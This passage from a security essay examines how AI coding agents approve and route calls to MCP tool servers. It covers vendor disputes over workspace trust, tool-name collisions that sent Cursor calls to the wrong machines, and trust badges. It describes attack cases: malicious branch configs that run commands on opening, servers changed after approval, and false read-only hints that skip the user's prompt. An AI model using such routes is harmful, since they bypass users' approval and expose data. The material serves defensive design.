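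Researchers at the security company Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. In their tests of that version, any change to the configuration, even an added space, triggered a new prompt. Cursor acknowledged the flaw in an advisory, and The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 7.2 out of 10.

The second case is from Kev Breen's *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (Immersive Labs, 2026), which describes an open-source maintainer who once told Claude Code to trust the project's folder. Months later, a stranger proposes a bug fix, and the maintainer switches to the stranger's branch, a separate version of the project's files, to review it. The branch contains a configuration file for a server named after Playwright, a popular tool for testing websites. As soon as the maintainer opens Claude Code, it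 runs the command in that file to find out what tools the server offers. Claude Code shows no prompt first, and it runs the command even if nobody has signed in.

Anthropic replied to Breen that Claude Code was working as designed. In its workspace trust model, users make the security decision when they trust a folder, and that decision covers the project's configuration and anything checked out later, including other branches. Anthropic said that running the configuration after a change of branch therefore "does not cross a security boundary", and that VS Code's Workspace Trust works the same way.

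In Cursor, a server stayed approved after it was changed, while in Breen's case, the user's trust in a folder extended to a server that did not yet exist. But Belt found Cursor's flaw in Claude Code as well. The versions Belt tested stored only the names of approved servers and never checked the command, arguments, environment or address again. Anthropic closed that report too, saying that anyone who can change a project's files already has considerable trust within the project.

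Anthropic's position is consistent, and a developer who runs a project's code is exposed to whoever writes it, but the comparison with VS Code is only partly right. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* points out that VS Code also asks the user to confirm an MCP server when its configuration changes, whatever the user decided about the folder. Code review also can't protect the maintainer in Breen's example, who opened the branch to review it. Breen objects that trusting a project differs from trusting every branch anyone proposes. That seems right, because the user who answers the dialog can judge only the files in the folder at the time.

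It is less clear why Breen saw no prompt for the server itself. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 describes a separate approval for a project's servers in interactive sessions. The behavior might have changed between versions, or Breen might have already chosen to approve all of the project's servers. The security company Adversa AI found that a project's own settings could approve its server once the user trusted the folder. It also found that version 2.1 of Claude Code had replaced a dialog that warned about MCP servers with a general safety question that didn't mention them.

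Sometimes nobody is present to answer a prompt. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an automated version of Claude Code on GitHub that approved every server in a project, including servers an outsider had added in a proposed change. Without a user present, the application should refuse a new or changed server unless an administrator has already approved it.

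### The cost of asking again

Mindgard reported the same gap in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI in February 2026, and all three companies declined to treat it as a security flaw. OpenAI objected that a prompt after every change could cause approval fatigue. Mindgard answered that a project's server configuration often doesn't change for months, so most users would see no extra prompts in a typical week. That is plausible for commands and addresses, although Mindgard gave no measurements. Breen, who also proposes storing hashes, concedes that some users would approve the new prompts without reading them.

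The objection is stronger for program files and tool lists, which change with ordinary updates. An employee with ten local servers that each update once a month would see about 120 prompts a year, nearly all for harmless changes. The application can avoid some prompts by comparing what the configuration means instead of its exact text. For example, Cursor's prompt for an extra space between two entries is unnecessary because the space doesn't change what will run, though an extra space inside an argument may matter.

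Verification can replace other prompts. Claude Code used to ask users to approve changes to settings that their organisation manages centrally. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.218 Major Updates* (2026), in July it stopped asking about harmless feature and cost settings. By the end of October, Anthropic had removed the prompt for settings fetched from its own service, and Claude Code now refuses a stored copy that fails verification. An application could likewise accept an update without asking if it has a valid signature from the same publisher and the command and tool list haven't changed.

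The application should always prompt the user when a server's command, address or publisher changes, because such changes are rare and can put a different party in control. It should also prompt for a new tool or a rewritten description, at least for servers that can perform sensitive actions. Unsigned updates are the hardest case. If the application had asked about each one, users of the counterfeit Postmark server would have seen a prompt at version 1.0.16, but most of them would probably have approved it.

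## Keeping the server's identity attached to the call

An identity record improves an approval prompt only if the application can still match the record to the call the model proposes. That link is easy to lose because the model returns only a tool name, and the application has to use that name to find the server.

### How often names collide

Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) includes a survey of tool names on servers from two public catalogues, Smithery and Docker MCP Hub. The researchers started each server and recorded its tools. After they removed duplicates and servers that were empty or wouldn't start, 1,470 servers remained, with 12,643 tools. They found name collisions between 775 of these tools, about 6%.

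The most common shared name was "search", on 32 servers. The next most common were get_user and execute_query, on 11 each. Nine servers had a tool called send_message, the shared name in the quarterly report example, and eight had one called execute_command. Several of the most common collisions therefore involve tools that send or change something, and these are the tools for which a call to the wrong server does the most harm.

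The 6% figure is for a whole catalogue of servers. Most users connect only a handful, so their risk of a collision is probably small. But some people connect two copies of the same server, one for testing and one for production, and then every name collides.

The survey also found many names that differ only slightly, such as web_search, websearch and search_web. An application can route these correctly because no two are identical, but a user who sees "web_search" in an approval prompt still can't tell which company will receive the query.

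### Rejecting, prefixing or keeping a pair

The simplest remedy is to reject duplicate tool names. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, raises an error by default when two local servers offer tools with the same name. *모델 컨텍스트 프로토콜 (MCP)*, the Korean edition of the library's guide, explains that the model could not safely choose between the tools.

Refusing duplicate tool names is safe but can stop people from working. In *Resolving Tools Name Conflicts with Multiple MCP Node in AI Agent*, a user of the automation program n8n had one server for a development copy of Grafana, a monitoring tool, and another for the production copy. n8n reported multiple tools with the same name, so the agent could not use both servers.

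The second remedy is to put the server's name in front of the tool's. The Agents SDK has an option for this, which renames the search tool on a server called docs to mcp_docs__search. The SDK gives the model the longer name but still calls the original tool on the original server.

The third is to keep the server identifier and the tool name as separate values. By March 2026, Cursor's agent called MCP tools through a general tool with one field for the server and another for the tool, as a bug report titled *allMcpTool schema missing arguments field* shows. A drawback of this design was that the model sometimes left out arguments the MCP tool needed, even though the general tool accepted them, according to Cursor's staff.

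A developer can avoid that problem by giving the model ordinary prefixed names and keeping the pairs in a table that only the application uses. The model then has a complete definition of each tool, and the application never has to parse a name.

### How prefixes go wrong

Suppose an employer runs two servers. The mail_archive server holds the permanent archive that the company must keep by law, and its delete tool erases a message for good. The mail server has a tool named archive_delete, which removes a message from the employee's own archive folder. The application joins the server and tool names with an underscore, so both tools become mail_archive_delete.

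| Server | Tool | Name the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| mail_archive | delete | mail_archive_delete |
| mail | archive_delete | mail_archive_delete |

An application that splits the combined name at the first underscore will always choose the mail server, and one that splits it at the last underscore will always choose the permanent archive. Looking the name up in a table doesn't help if the second entry has silently replaced the first.

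A longer separator, such as two underscores, makes this rarer but doesn't rule it out. The Model Context Protocol recommends using only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots in tool names. According to *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, OpenAI's interface accepts all of these except the dot. Any separator that OpenAI accepts may therefore also occur in a tool's name.

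The application can control the server's half of the name, though. If it uses its own identifiers, such as srv-7f3a, and never puts an underscore in one, the first underscore always marks the end of the identifier. But srv-7f3a gives the model no information about the server. If the application instead looks names up in a table that rejects duplicate entries, it can use more readable names and doesn't have to split them. According to *MCP Tool Namespace Unification* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, switched from splitting names to using a structured type in 2026, because tool names that contained double underscores or dots could collide with its separators.

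Cleaning up server names can create new collisions, as in the approval check that Belt found in Claude Code. hashwnath's earlier proposal for the Agents SDK's option, *feat(mcp): #1167 add include_server_in_tool_names option to avoid duplicate name collisions*, also replaced special characters in server names with underscores. An automated review found that two servers could then get the same prefix, and one server's tool would silently replace the other's. hashwnath moved the duplicate check so that it also ran after the names had their prefixes. *McpLoadServersOptions* describes a similar replacement in Strands Agents, another agent library, where the dot in awslabs.foo becomes an underscore, so a developer using that option needs the same check.

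Length limits are another problem. An early Model Context Protocol proposal recommended tool names of at most 64 characters and listed no security implications. The current specification recommends up to 128, but OpenAI's interface rejected a 66-character name because its own limit was 64.

Prefixes count toward that limit. yautja_cetanu, a contributor to the web publishing system Drupal, reported that Drupal kept its tool names within 64 characters, but Claude Code then added a prefix containing the server's name. A name of about 50 characters grew to about 70 and caused an error. One workaround was to rename the server from "drupal-local" to "dl", but a prompt that takes its server name from the prefix would then display "dl".

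An error is still better than a silent cut. Fenner and Brandt, in *agent*, describe a 2025 change to the code editor Zed that shortens the server's part of a name when the whole exceeds 64 characters. Take two servers called company-database-server-production and company-database-server-staging, which both offer a tool with this 40-character name:

`list_customer_records_with_contact_notes`

The tool's name and the separator leave 23 characters for the server's name, so both servers become "company-database-server", losing the only part that distinguished production from staging. The code was meant to drop tools whose names still clashed, but it compared the new names only with the original ones, so it would have kept both tools under the same name.

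### One record for the prompt and the router

The application can avoid all of these faults by identifying the server once, before it draws the prompt, and using that answer for everything that follows:

1. When it merges the tool lists, it stores a server identifier and the original tool name for each name it gives the model, and stops if a name is already in the table.
2. When the model proposes a call, it looks up the name and creates a record of the call.
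3. It draws the prompt from that record.
4. If the user approves, it attaches the approval to the record.
5. It chooses the connection by the record's server identifier and sends the original tool name.

In the quarterly report example, a call that is about to go to the notes server would have this record:

| Field | Value | Use in the prompt | Use in routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | call-118 | Matches the user's answer to the call | Confirms that this call has an approval |
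| Server identifier | srv-7f3a | Finds the label "Meeting notes" | Finds the connection |
| Tool name | send_message | Displayed | Sent to the server |
| Arguments | Auditors' address, text of the report | Displayed | Sent to the server |

The employee sees "Meeting notes" and the router uses srv-7f3a, but both come from the same field, so a mistake in step 2 would show up in the prompt, where the employee can catch it. A second lookup after the approval would allow the same kind of mismatch as in the macOS flaw Gregory found.

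If the notes server disconnects while the dialog is open, the application should cancel the call and must not look for another server with a send_message tool. It should also check that the server's identity record hasn't changed since it drew the prompt.

Even with correct routing, the model may choose a server the user didn't mean when two similar ones are connected. In the forum thread *How response api dealing with two mcp with different server_label*, a developer connected two copies of the same documentation server and found that the model only ever used the first. Another member replied that this was expected, since either copy could answer the question. OpenAI's output kept the server's label in a separate field from the tool's name, so the developer could see which copy had answered. An approval prompt that showed the label would let a user correct the model's choice before the call.

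### Calls that Cursor sent to the wrong server

Cursor gave its model tool names with a server prefix, such as mcp_github_list_issues, but through most of 2025 it seems to have chosen the server by the part after the prefix. In *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a user of version 0.48.2 asked for a file from the note-taking program Obsidian, and the request went to GitHub's server. In *MCP tools with name conflicts aren't routed correctly*, a user of version 0.49.6 had connected GitHub and the project tracker Linear, which both offer list_issues. Calls meant for Linear went to GitHub. After the user reversed the order of the servers in the configuration, calls meant for GitHub went to Linear.

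These users noticed because the tools took different arguments. GitHub's tools, for example, returned an error without the name of a repository's owner. In October 2025, a user reported in *MCP Server Tool Collision* that a request to list tables in Airtable, an online database, had gone to Supabase's tool. The user saw only an error about an unrecognized argument, and had to work out from the argument's name which server had rejected it.

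Two copies of the same server accept the same arguments, so a call sent to the wrong copy still succeeds. The user who reported *CRITICAL BUG* in November ran commands with full administrator rights on several machines. Commands meant for one machine ran on another listed earlier in the configuration file. The user suspected that Cursor stored the tool's basic name without the server's name. A member of Cursor's staff said this analysis looked accurate and escalated the report. In another thread that month, *Cursor MCP server subsystem is totally SNAFU*, staff listed wrong-server calls as a confirmed problem and called the routing bug a high priority because of security concerns.

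*MCP Tool Routing Ignores Server Name*, from December, describes a user who had connected two accounts at Snowflake, a database hosting company. The connections' names, "nonphi" and "deid", suggest that the user kept two kinds of health data apart, but all the queries went to one account. The user proved this by checking the current account through each connection, and both checks returned the same one.

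The closest case to a false approval prompt is *Cursor still calls the wrong MCP tools*, a user report from January 2026. The user had the same tools on two machines. Cursor's chat named the intended server, but the tool ran on the other one. The report doesn't describe an approval prompt, but a prompt that took the server's name from the same place as the chat would also have been wrong, and approving it would have authorized a command on the wrong machine.

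Cursor version 2.3 fixed the problem for the Snowflake user in early January. But in version 2.3.34, another user, whose company runs a separate remote server for each customer, still saw every call go to one customer's system. Cursor's staff replied in *Cursor MCP client confused by multiple tenants of same system* that everyone who had confirmed the fix was using local servers, so it might not cover remote ones. The staff expected version 2.4 to fix the problem for the user with two machines.

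Later reports describe a safer problem, in which calls fail or tools are missing rather than calls going to the wrong server. *Multiple HTTP MCP servers in one project*, from March 2026, describes two remote servers connected in version 2.6.21. The agent could use only one, and calls to the other failed with a message that the server did not exist. *MCP server connected in UI but tools not available to Agent runtime*, a mid-2026 report on version 3.7.42, also concerns missing tools. The misrouting is probably fixed, though this is somewhat less certain for remote servers because none of these users confirmed that version 2.4 had solved it for them. A developer who relies on Cursor with two similar remote servers can repeat the Snowflake user's test by requesting information from each server that only that server can provide.

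### A name for the model and a name for the user

An application can tell servers apart internally and still show the user an ambiguous tool name, as Zed did in its first fix for name collisions. Fenner wrote in *agent* (2025) that requests had been failing when two servers registered the same tool name. Zed began adding the server's name to the front of the tool name it gave the model, but its interface still showed the name the server had supplied.

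That choice is reasonable on a settings page, where the user can see which server a tool belongs to, and Zed's tool picker did keep the server's identifier with each entry. An approval prompt usually lacks that context, so the employee couldn't tell apart the two send_message tools with the same display name, although the model could.

Zed's follow-up change added prefixes only when servers had tools with the same name. This keeps most names short, but a tool's name can change when the user adds or removes another server. If the employee removed the mail server, "send_message" could then refer to the notes server's tool. A standing approval stored under that name would cover the wrong server, which is another reason to store approvals under the server identifier. Zed (2025) listed another fix for servers with identical tool names in its release of 3 July 2025.

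The Agents SDK requires developers to give each hosted server, which OpenAI calls on the agent's behalf, a label for use in events and traces. But the sample approval prompt in OpenAI's English guide, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, leaves out this label and prints only the tool's name and parameters. The Korean edition from June 2026 has the same sample. The SDK's option to add server names doesn't help with hosted servers, because it applies only to tools that the SDK calls directly. A developer who copies the sample will need to add the server's label to show users where a call comes from.

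### Gateways and sub-agents

A gateway is a server that passes calls to other servers. The application connects only to the gateway, so its identity record and its domain or publisher checks cover the gateway, not the servers behind it.

Companies have good reasons to use a gateway. Cloudflare's *Tool and prompt aliases for MCP server portals* describes one where administrators can rename other companies' tools and rewrite their descriptions. In its example, super_cool_tool becomes search_customer_records, which is clearly better for both the model and the user. Cloudflare marks such tools "Modified" in the administrators' list, but the application receives only the new name and description. An employee who looks up search_customer_records in the original server's documentation won't find it.

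People on the forum also suggested a gateway as a workaround for Cursor's routing bug. This proxy would give each server a distinct name and route the calls itself. That may well send calls to the right place, but the application would then be connected to one server instead of several. A prompt that reads "from: proxy" would be accurate for every call but wouldn't help the user choose between them.

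The gateway could report the name of the server it will call along with each tool. MCP's tool entries have no field for this, so the gateway and the application would have to agree on one. The application can't verify the name, so the prompt should show who supplied it, for example as "Meeting notes, through Work gateway (name supplied by the gateway)". The name is probably reliable enough if the employer runs the gateway, but much less reliable if the gateway is a package the employee found online.

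Sub-agents add a similar layer inside the application. Microsoft's Magentic-One system has a main agent that assigns work to other agents, which write code, run commands, browse the web and read files. Microsoft considered adding an agent that uses GitHub's MCP server. The main agent would then have to choose between the command line, the website and the MCP server for every GitHub task. These routes may have different permissions, since signing in to the MCP server doesn't sign the user in on the website.

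A prompt that names only "the coding assistant" would look the same for all three. The sub-agent should pass the full call record to the application, including the server identifier. If it passes only a summary, such as "update the GitHub issue", which a model may have written, the application has to guess the route. The sub-agent's name can help a user follow a long task, but it doesn't replace the server's name.

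### An editor that displays the agent's own report

In the cases so far, the program that shows the approval prompt also makes the tool call. With some code editors, the agent is a separate program that has its own connections to MCP servers, and the editor displays what the agent reports. The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) is a standard for communication between editors and agents.

ACP originally gave the editor a title for each call, such as "Reading configuration file", and a broad category, such as "read", but had no field for the tool's name. benbrandt proposed an optional name field in July 2026, and the project completed the change on 17 September. An agent can also include the name in a permission request, so an editor can show "Reading configuration file" with "read_file" beneath it.

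This is an improvement, but the field still doesn't identify the server. ACP defines no format for the name and gives it no meaning for authorization. An agent that adds prefixes reports the name with the prefix, and the editor can't reliably separate the two parts. The name mail_archive_delete would still be ambiguous, and the editor wouldn't have the agent's table to resolve it. benbrandt rejected inferring a tool's name from the title or the arguments because the result would be unreliable. The same objection applies to inferring the server from the tool's name, so a separate field for the server would be better.

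Even with such a field, the editor would only be repeating what the agent reported, because it can verify which agent it started but can't see the agent's connections. An accurate prompt would name the agent as the source, as in "Codex reports that this call goes to Work mail". If the editor supplied the list of servers itself, it could also check the reported server against that list and refuse the call if the server wasn't on it. That would catch a mistaken name, but an agent could still falsely report a listed server while calling a different one.

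### Naming a party that acts inside another

A similar question arises in web browsers when a page embeds a frame from another site. For example, a news site may embed a video-call service that needs the camera. Chrome generally shows the camera request under the news site's name, the one in the address bar. The news site must first delegate camera access to the frame in the page's code. Otherwise, the browser blocks the request without asking the user.

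This makes sense because the user chose to visit the news site and may never have heard of the service inside it. The news site also decided which services to embed and can remove them, so it is fair to hold it responsible for them. A frame also can't use a misleading name to get the user's consent.

But the prompt doesn't tell the user who will receive the video. Someone who trusts the news site with the camera might not trust the embedded company, but can't refuse it without knowing it is there. The permission also belongs to the news site, which can later delegate the camera to a different frame without a new prompt. By contrast, when an embedded site asks Safari for access to its own cookies, the prompt names both sites, because the user is deciding whether the embedded site may recognise them on the site they are visiting.

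An employer's gateway most closely resembles the news site, because the employer chose the servers behind it and can remove them, and employees know the employer's name better than its suppliers' names. An ordinary host application is different, because the user often added the servers and the model chooses among them during the task. A prompt that named only the application would make the application's developer appear to vouch for a server the developer may never have seen.

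For a sensitive action, the prompt should therefore name the server that will receive the call and any gateway or agent the call passes through. When the application can verify only the gateway, the prompt should name the gateway and warn that it may pass the data on. In the quarterly report example, an employee who sees only "Work gateway" might assume that the report will stay within the company, while "Work gateway, which can send this to outside services" would give the employee a reason to ask where the report is going.

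## Deciding and showing how far a server is trusted

Even when a prompt names the right server, the user still has to judge how far to rely on it. Applications often help by showing a badge or the word "trusted". The Model Context Protocol's rule on tool annotations also depends on whether a server is "trusted", but the specification doesn't define the word.

### What "trusted" can mean

A trust level is a stated judgement of how far a user can rely on a server, together with the grounds for it. Different grounds support quite different judgements. An application might label a server trusted because somebody verified its publisher, reviewed its code or tested its behaviour. It might also do so because an organisation has permitted its staff to use the server, or because the current user has approved it before.

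In the quarterly report example, suppose a company called Tracker Ltd runs the issue tracker's server, and a public directory has verified the company's name and tested the tools.

| | Work mail | Meeting notes | Issue tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Employer's own domain | Not verified | Company name verified |
| Review | None outside the company | None | A directory tested the tools in October |
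| Employer's permission | IT department added it | None | For tickets only |
| Employee's own approval | Not needed | March | April |
| Line in the prompt | "Added by your employer" | "Publisher not verified. You added this in March." | "Run by Tracker Ltd. Your employer allows it for tickets only." |

An application would have some basis for putting a green check beside each of the three. But the employee needs to know where the quarterly report is allowed to go, and that depends only on the employer's permission, not on Tracker Ltd's verified name or the employee's own click in March.

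The lines in the last row state who made the judgement, so the employee can weigh it. The prompt has room for only one or two grounds for trust, and the best choice depends on the call. The employer's permission matters most for a call that sends company data, while the publisher and any review matter more for a call that runs code. "You added this" is the weakest ground, because users of the counterfeit Postmark server had added it themselves.

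### Hints that need trust first

Trust can also decide whether a prompt appears. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four hints to each tool describing its behaviour. The defaults are deliberately cautious, so an application should assume the worst about a tool without hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Hint | What it describes | Assumed if missing | What a false claim can cause |
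|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | No | The application skips the approval prompt |
| destructiveHint | Whether a change may destroy something rather than add to it | Yes | The application omits a warning |
| idempotentHint | Whether repeating the same call is safe | No | The application retries and sends an email twice |
| openWorldHint | Whether the tool deals with outside parties | Yes | The application treats outside text as internal |

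Suppose the notes server marks its send_message tool as read-only. An application that relies on this hint may send the quarterly report without asking the employee for approval.

When the project reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. The project compromised by calling all annotations hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

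An application therefore needs some reason besides the hints themselves to trust a server before it believes them. If an untrusted server marks a tool as destructive, the application can still safely add a warning, because overstating the danger only causes an extra prompt. The application should ignore any hint from that server that would remove a prompt.

According to Model Context Protocol, a title is useful even from an untrusted server, since the worst outcome is a bad display name. That is fair for a list of tools, but Hosmer's stricter view is better for an approval prompt, where a title like the notes server's "Send work email" could mislead the user.

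The application can also classify tools itself. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model read each tool's name, description and schema and label what the tool could do. On 100 tools it had not seen before, chosen to include hard cases, the model's labels matched those of human annotators on the main action for 90% of tools and on the full set of actions for 69%. When the classification was uncertain, Yan's software asked the user.

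That reduces reliance on hints, but the classifier still reads text that the server wrote. Yan did not test it against deliberately misleading descriptions, and the human annotators saw only the same text, so the figures don't measure how often the labels matched what the tools did.

### Proposed trust labels

By March 2026, contributors had filed five proposals for new Model Context Protocol (MCP) annotations or closely related features. They included a secretHint, an unsafeOutputHint, a trustedHint and a broader set of trust and sensitivity labels from GitHub and OpenAI, which had found gaps in MCP when using it in their own products. In April, MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group to consider such proposals together and still listed the trust and sensitivity labels as a draft. None of the five was on MCP's list of accepted and final proposals in November, so designers can't rely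 on any of them yet.

New labels would help most where the server has no reason to lie. An honest mail server could mark a result as confidential, and the application could then warn the user before passing it to another server. But if a server sets its own trustedHint, as it sets every current annotation, a dishonest server can set it falsely. The project's maintainers proposed the good test of asking whether a label is a hint or a contract. They argued that a label that is useful only when true belongs in the part of the system that enforces permissions.

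Another draft, Tool Resolution, would let the application ask the server, just before a call, how the tool will behave. That could make hints more precise for a tool that can both read and delete, but the answer would still come from the server.

### What connector directories check

A directory listing can give an application an outside reason to trust a server. A listing in the official MCP Registry gives little reason, because the registry checks server names but leaves scanning the code to others. Companies that make agents run stricter directories, but the marks they give servers mean different things in different directories.

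Anthropic labels the connectors in Claude's directory, which are mostly other companies' MCP servers, as Verified or Community. A third label, Custom, covers connectors that users add themselves. A checkmark on a Verified connector means that Anthropic tested its tools for quality and compatibility. Anthropic states that the testing is not a security audit and that the developer can change the tools afterwards. Before a user connects a Community connector, Claude shows a reminder that nobody has reviewed it in depth.

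New submissions go through an automatic scan and normally become Community connectors. Anthropic may then choose some for Verified review if they appear highly useful to Claude's users. This is a sensible way to ration reviewers' time, but it means the checkmark partly reflects demand, and a safe but obscure connector could never get one.

Anthropic's criteria require developers to put reading and writing in separate tools, describe each tool accurately and avoid descriptions that tell Claude how to behave. The server's domain should match the service. Every tool also needs a title and the applicable hint, because Claude uses the hints to set permissions. Read-only tools can run without a prompt for each call, while destructive tools always prompt. Anthropic says tools run the same way under either label, so it seems that a read-only hint can remove a prompt even for a Community connector,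 whose tools no reviewer has tested by hand.

OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* put more weight on the publisher. Developers must verify a personal or business name before publishing under it, and must justify the hints for each tool. In the OpenAI forum thread *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer describes a rejection for hints that didn't appear to match a tool's behaviour and a name that didn't match the verified one.

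OpenAI, Anthropic and the protocol's maintainers don't quite agree on when a hint should mark a tool as destructive. The maintainers advise marking a tool as non-destructive if it only adds something, which is arguably all that sending an email does. OpenAI counts sending a message that can't be recalled as destructive. Anthropic uses the hint for tools that modify or delete data. A developer could therefore follow the maintainers' advice, mark send_message as non-destructive, and have OpenAI reject the tool. An application that takes hints from several directories should check which definition each directory uses.

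Both companies continue to check servers after listing them. OpenAI periodically fetches each server's tools and compares them with the published definitions. A deleted tool disappears from the list at once, a new tool becomes available only after it passes automated checks, and a changed tool keeps its old definition until the new definition passes. But OpenAI keeps only the definitions, not the server's code, so a change to the code takes effect before any scan. A change like the one line added to the counterfeit Postmark server can leave every definition unchanged.

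Docker (2025) goes further for the local servers it builds for its MCP Catalog. It ties each one to an exact revision of the source code, and AI agents review the code changes in every proposed update before people make the final decision. This review has a real chance of catching that extra line, but Docker can't do it for a remote server whose operator keeps the code private. The catalog's icons show whether a server comes from a "known publisher" or from the community, not whether its code was reviewed, since Docker reviews the code in both cases.

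A check beside a server could mean that somebody tested its tools or knows its publisher. An application that draws on several directories should name the directory and say what it did, as in "Anthropic tested these tools in October", instead of replacing every directory's mark with the application's own badge.

### The company name in the address bar

Web browsers had a similar badge for years. A website's certificate lets the browser confirm that it has reached the right domain. For an extended validation (EV) certificate, the issuer also checks which legal entity runs the site, and browsers displayed that entity's name beside the address. Customers were supposed to notice if a fake bank site lacked the bank's name.

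In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), who all worked at Google, tested whether people reacted when the name was missing. They hid it from 1% of the users of Chrome's standard release and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group included millions of copies of the browser, and the main data covered two weeks in January 2019.

| Behaviour on EV sites | Name shown | Name hidden |
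|---|---|---|
| Submitted a form, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Used a saved credit card when Chrome offered it | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Started a download, per page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Opened the panel with details about the site, per page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. People who saw the name opened the panel more often but rarely did anything there, so many of the clicks may have been accidental. Among the 20 most visited EV sites, one had clearly fewer visits per user when the name was hidden.

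The team also surveyed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain, who saw a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC, some with the wrong country code beside the company's name. No more than 8% in any group remarked on the code, and it made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in. In another survey, 1,180 Americans saw a Google login page at a tinyurl.com address, and 85% said the site was Google when asked to identify it. None of the seven address bar designs the researchers tried significantly changed how willing people were to log in.

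The field experiment is limited because the sites were genuine and users were right to carry on. The researchers reply that a perfect copy would look the same to a user as the genuine site without its badge. That is reasonable, but it doesn't cover clumsier fakes, where a missing name might lead someone to check the address. The surveys used screenshots and put nobody's real password at risk, although people in a survey about logging in probably look harder than they do at home.

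Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, announced that version 77 would move the company name into the details panel. It argued that the badge didn't protect people as intended, took up space and could display confusing company names, but conceded that no single study had proved the badge useless. Thayer (2019), in *Intent to Ship*, relayed Mozilla's plan to do the same in Firefox 70, due that October. Apple had already dropped the company name from Safari in 2018.

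In the discussion of Mozilla's plan, Jakob Bohm objected that users would no longer see a difference between a company with a proven identity and someone who merely controlled a domain. Peter Gutmann replied that a decade of EV certificates had made no difference to security and had helped only the companies selling them. The PKI Consortium (2019), which speaks for the certificate industry, pointed out that Bank of America's EV certificate includes a company registration number and a confirmed business location, which could help police or a defrauded customer. The details panel provides this benefit just as well.

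### What carries over to agents

People don't notice a missing badge. If an application puts a check beside verified servers and nothing beside the others, an unverified server will look normal, so the application has to label it "publisher not verified".

Verified names can mislead, too. Mint.com, a personal finance site, had a certificate in the name of its owner, Intuit Inc., which many customers might not have recognised. One researcher got an EV certificate for a company called "Identity Verified", and another got one for a second "Stripe, Inc.", registered in a different state from the payments company. A dishonest publisher could try the same with a connector directory, so a verified business name should appear with the domain.

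The surveys also contain signs of over-trust. Many participants said the padlock made them feel comfortable about logging in, though it shows only that the browser has a secure connection to the domain in the address bar. A checkmark beside a server can lead to the same mistake. Anthropic's checkmark refers to a functional test, but an employee who sees it in a prompt could easily take it as a recommendation to approve the call.

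Other parts of the comparison are weaker. The company name was at the edge of the window while people were busy with the page, whereas an approval prompt interrupts them and requires an answer. Web users had generally chosen the site they were on, but in an agent the model chooses the server, so its name may be new to the user. A fake website can also reassure visitors with a familiar design, but the host application draws the approval prompt, so the server doesn't control how it looks. The study is therefore weak evidence against naming the server in a prompt, and much better evidence against relying on a small mark beside the name.

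### Badges, warnings and limits

A positive badge is most useful when the user is adding a server. Someone choosing between two packages called postmark-mcp could use a verified-publisher badge to decide. The badge also gives publishers a reason to get verified. In an approval prompt, the user usually has nothing to compare, so the badge helps little and risks making them trust the server too much.

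The second option is to leave ordinary servers unmarked and warn only about doubtful ones. In their slides, Thompson and colleagues compared this to a car, which has a "check engine" light but no "engine OK" light. They recommended active warnings for suspicious sites, partly because an earlier redesign of browsers' certificate warnings had reduced the share of people who clicked past them.

Warnings work only if they are rare. "Community" is the default label in Claude's directory, and an employer's internal server may not be in any directory. An application that warned about every server without a checkmark would warn constantly, often about the safest server the employee has. It would do better to warn about specific problems, such as a name that closely resembles another server's or a publisher that has changed since the user approved the server.

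The third option is for the trust level to change what the server may do, which protects even users who never read the prompt. Windows does this with servers that lack a package identity, and Anthropic lets a directory connector show embedded websites only if the connector is Verified. Willison (2025) described a scheme by Tim Kellogg in which an agent's operator colours each tool red if it can expose the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action. The operator can then stop the agent from mixing red and blue tools. Because the operator assigns the colours, a server can't choose the colours of its own tools.

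Each ground should relax only the rule it bears on:

| Ground | What the application may relax | What it should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Verified publisher | The notice that the publisher is unknown | Prompts for sensitive actions |
| Review of this version | Prompts for tools the reviewer confirmed as read-only | A new check when the tools change |
| Employer's permission | The block on sending company data | The employer's limits on which data |
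| User's earlier approval | The question of whether to start the server | Prompts for new tools and sensitive actions |

Under these rules, the application would stop the notes server from receiving the quarterly report, whatever the employee clicked. A single overall score would be simpler to build, but it would let a verified name make up for a missing permission.

Limits can also block legitimate work when a server's trust level is set too low, and an employee with a deadline may then look for a way around them or press the IT department to trust everything. The application can enforce limits by refusing to send a call, but only a sandbox or network controls can stop a local server from sending data elsewhere by itself. A high trust level for the issue tracker's server reflects trust in the company that runs it, not in the strangers who write tickets.

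Limits are still the best choice for the main protection, because the other two options depend on the user's attention. The prompt can then state in words the reason for the server's trust level and add a warning when something specific is wrong, and badges can stay in the directory.

### Lowering and withdrawing a level

A trust level describes a server on a particular date. The application should store each of its grounds for trusting the server with the source, the date and the version covered, and recheck them whenever it checks the server's identity. If the server adds a tool, an earlier review no longer counts as grounds for trust until somebody reviews the new tool, but the publisher's name remains verified. A change of publisher invalidates nearly all the grounds. Model Context Protocol's security group is considering whether a change after approval should count as a new version,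 a reason to ask for approval again or a security event, so developers don't have a common rule yet.

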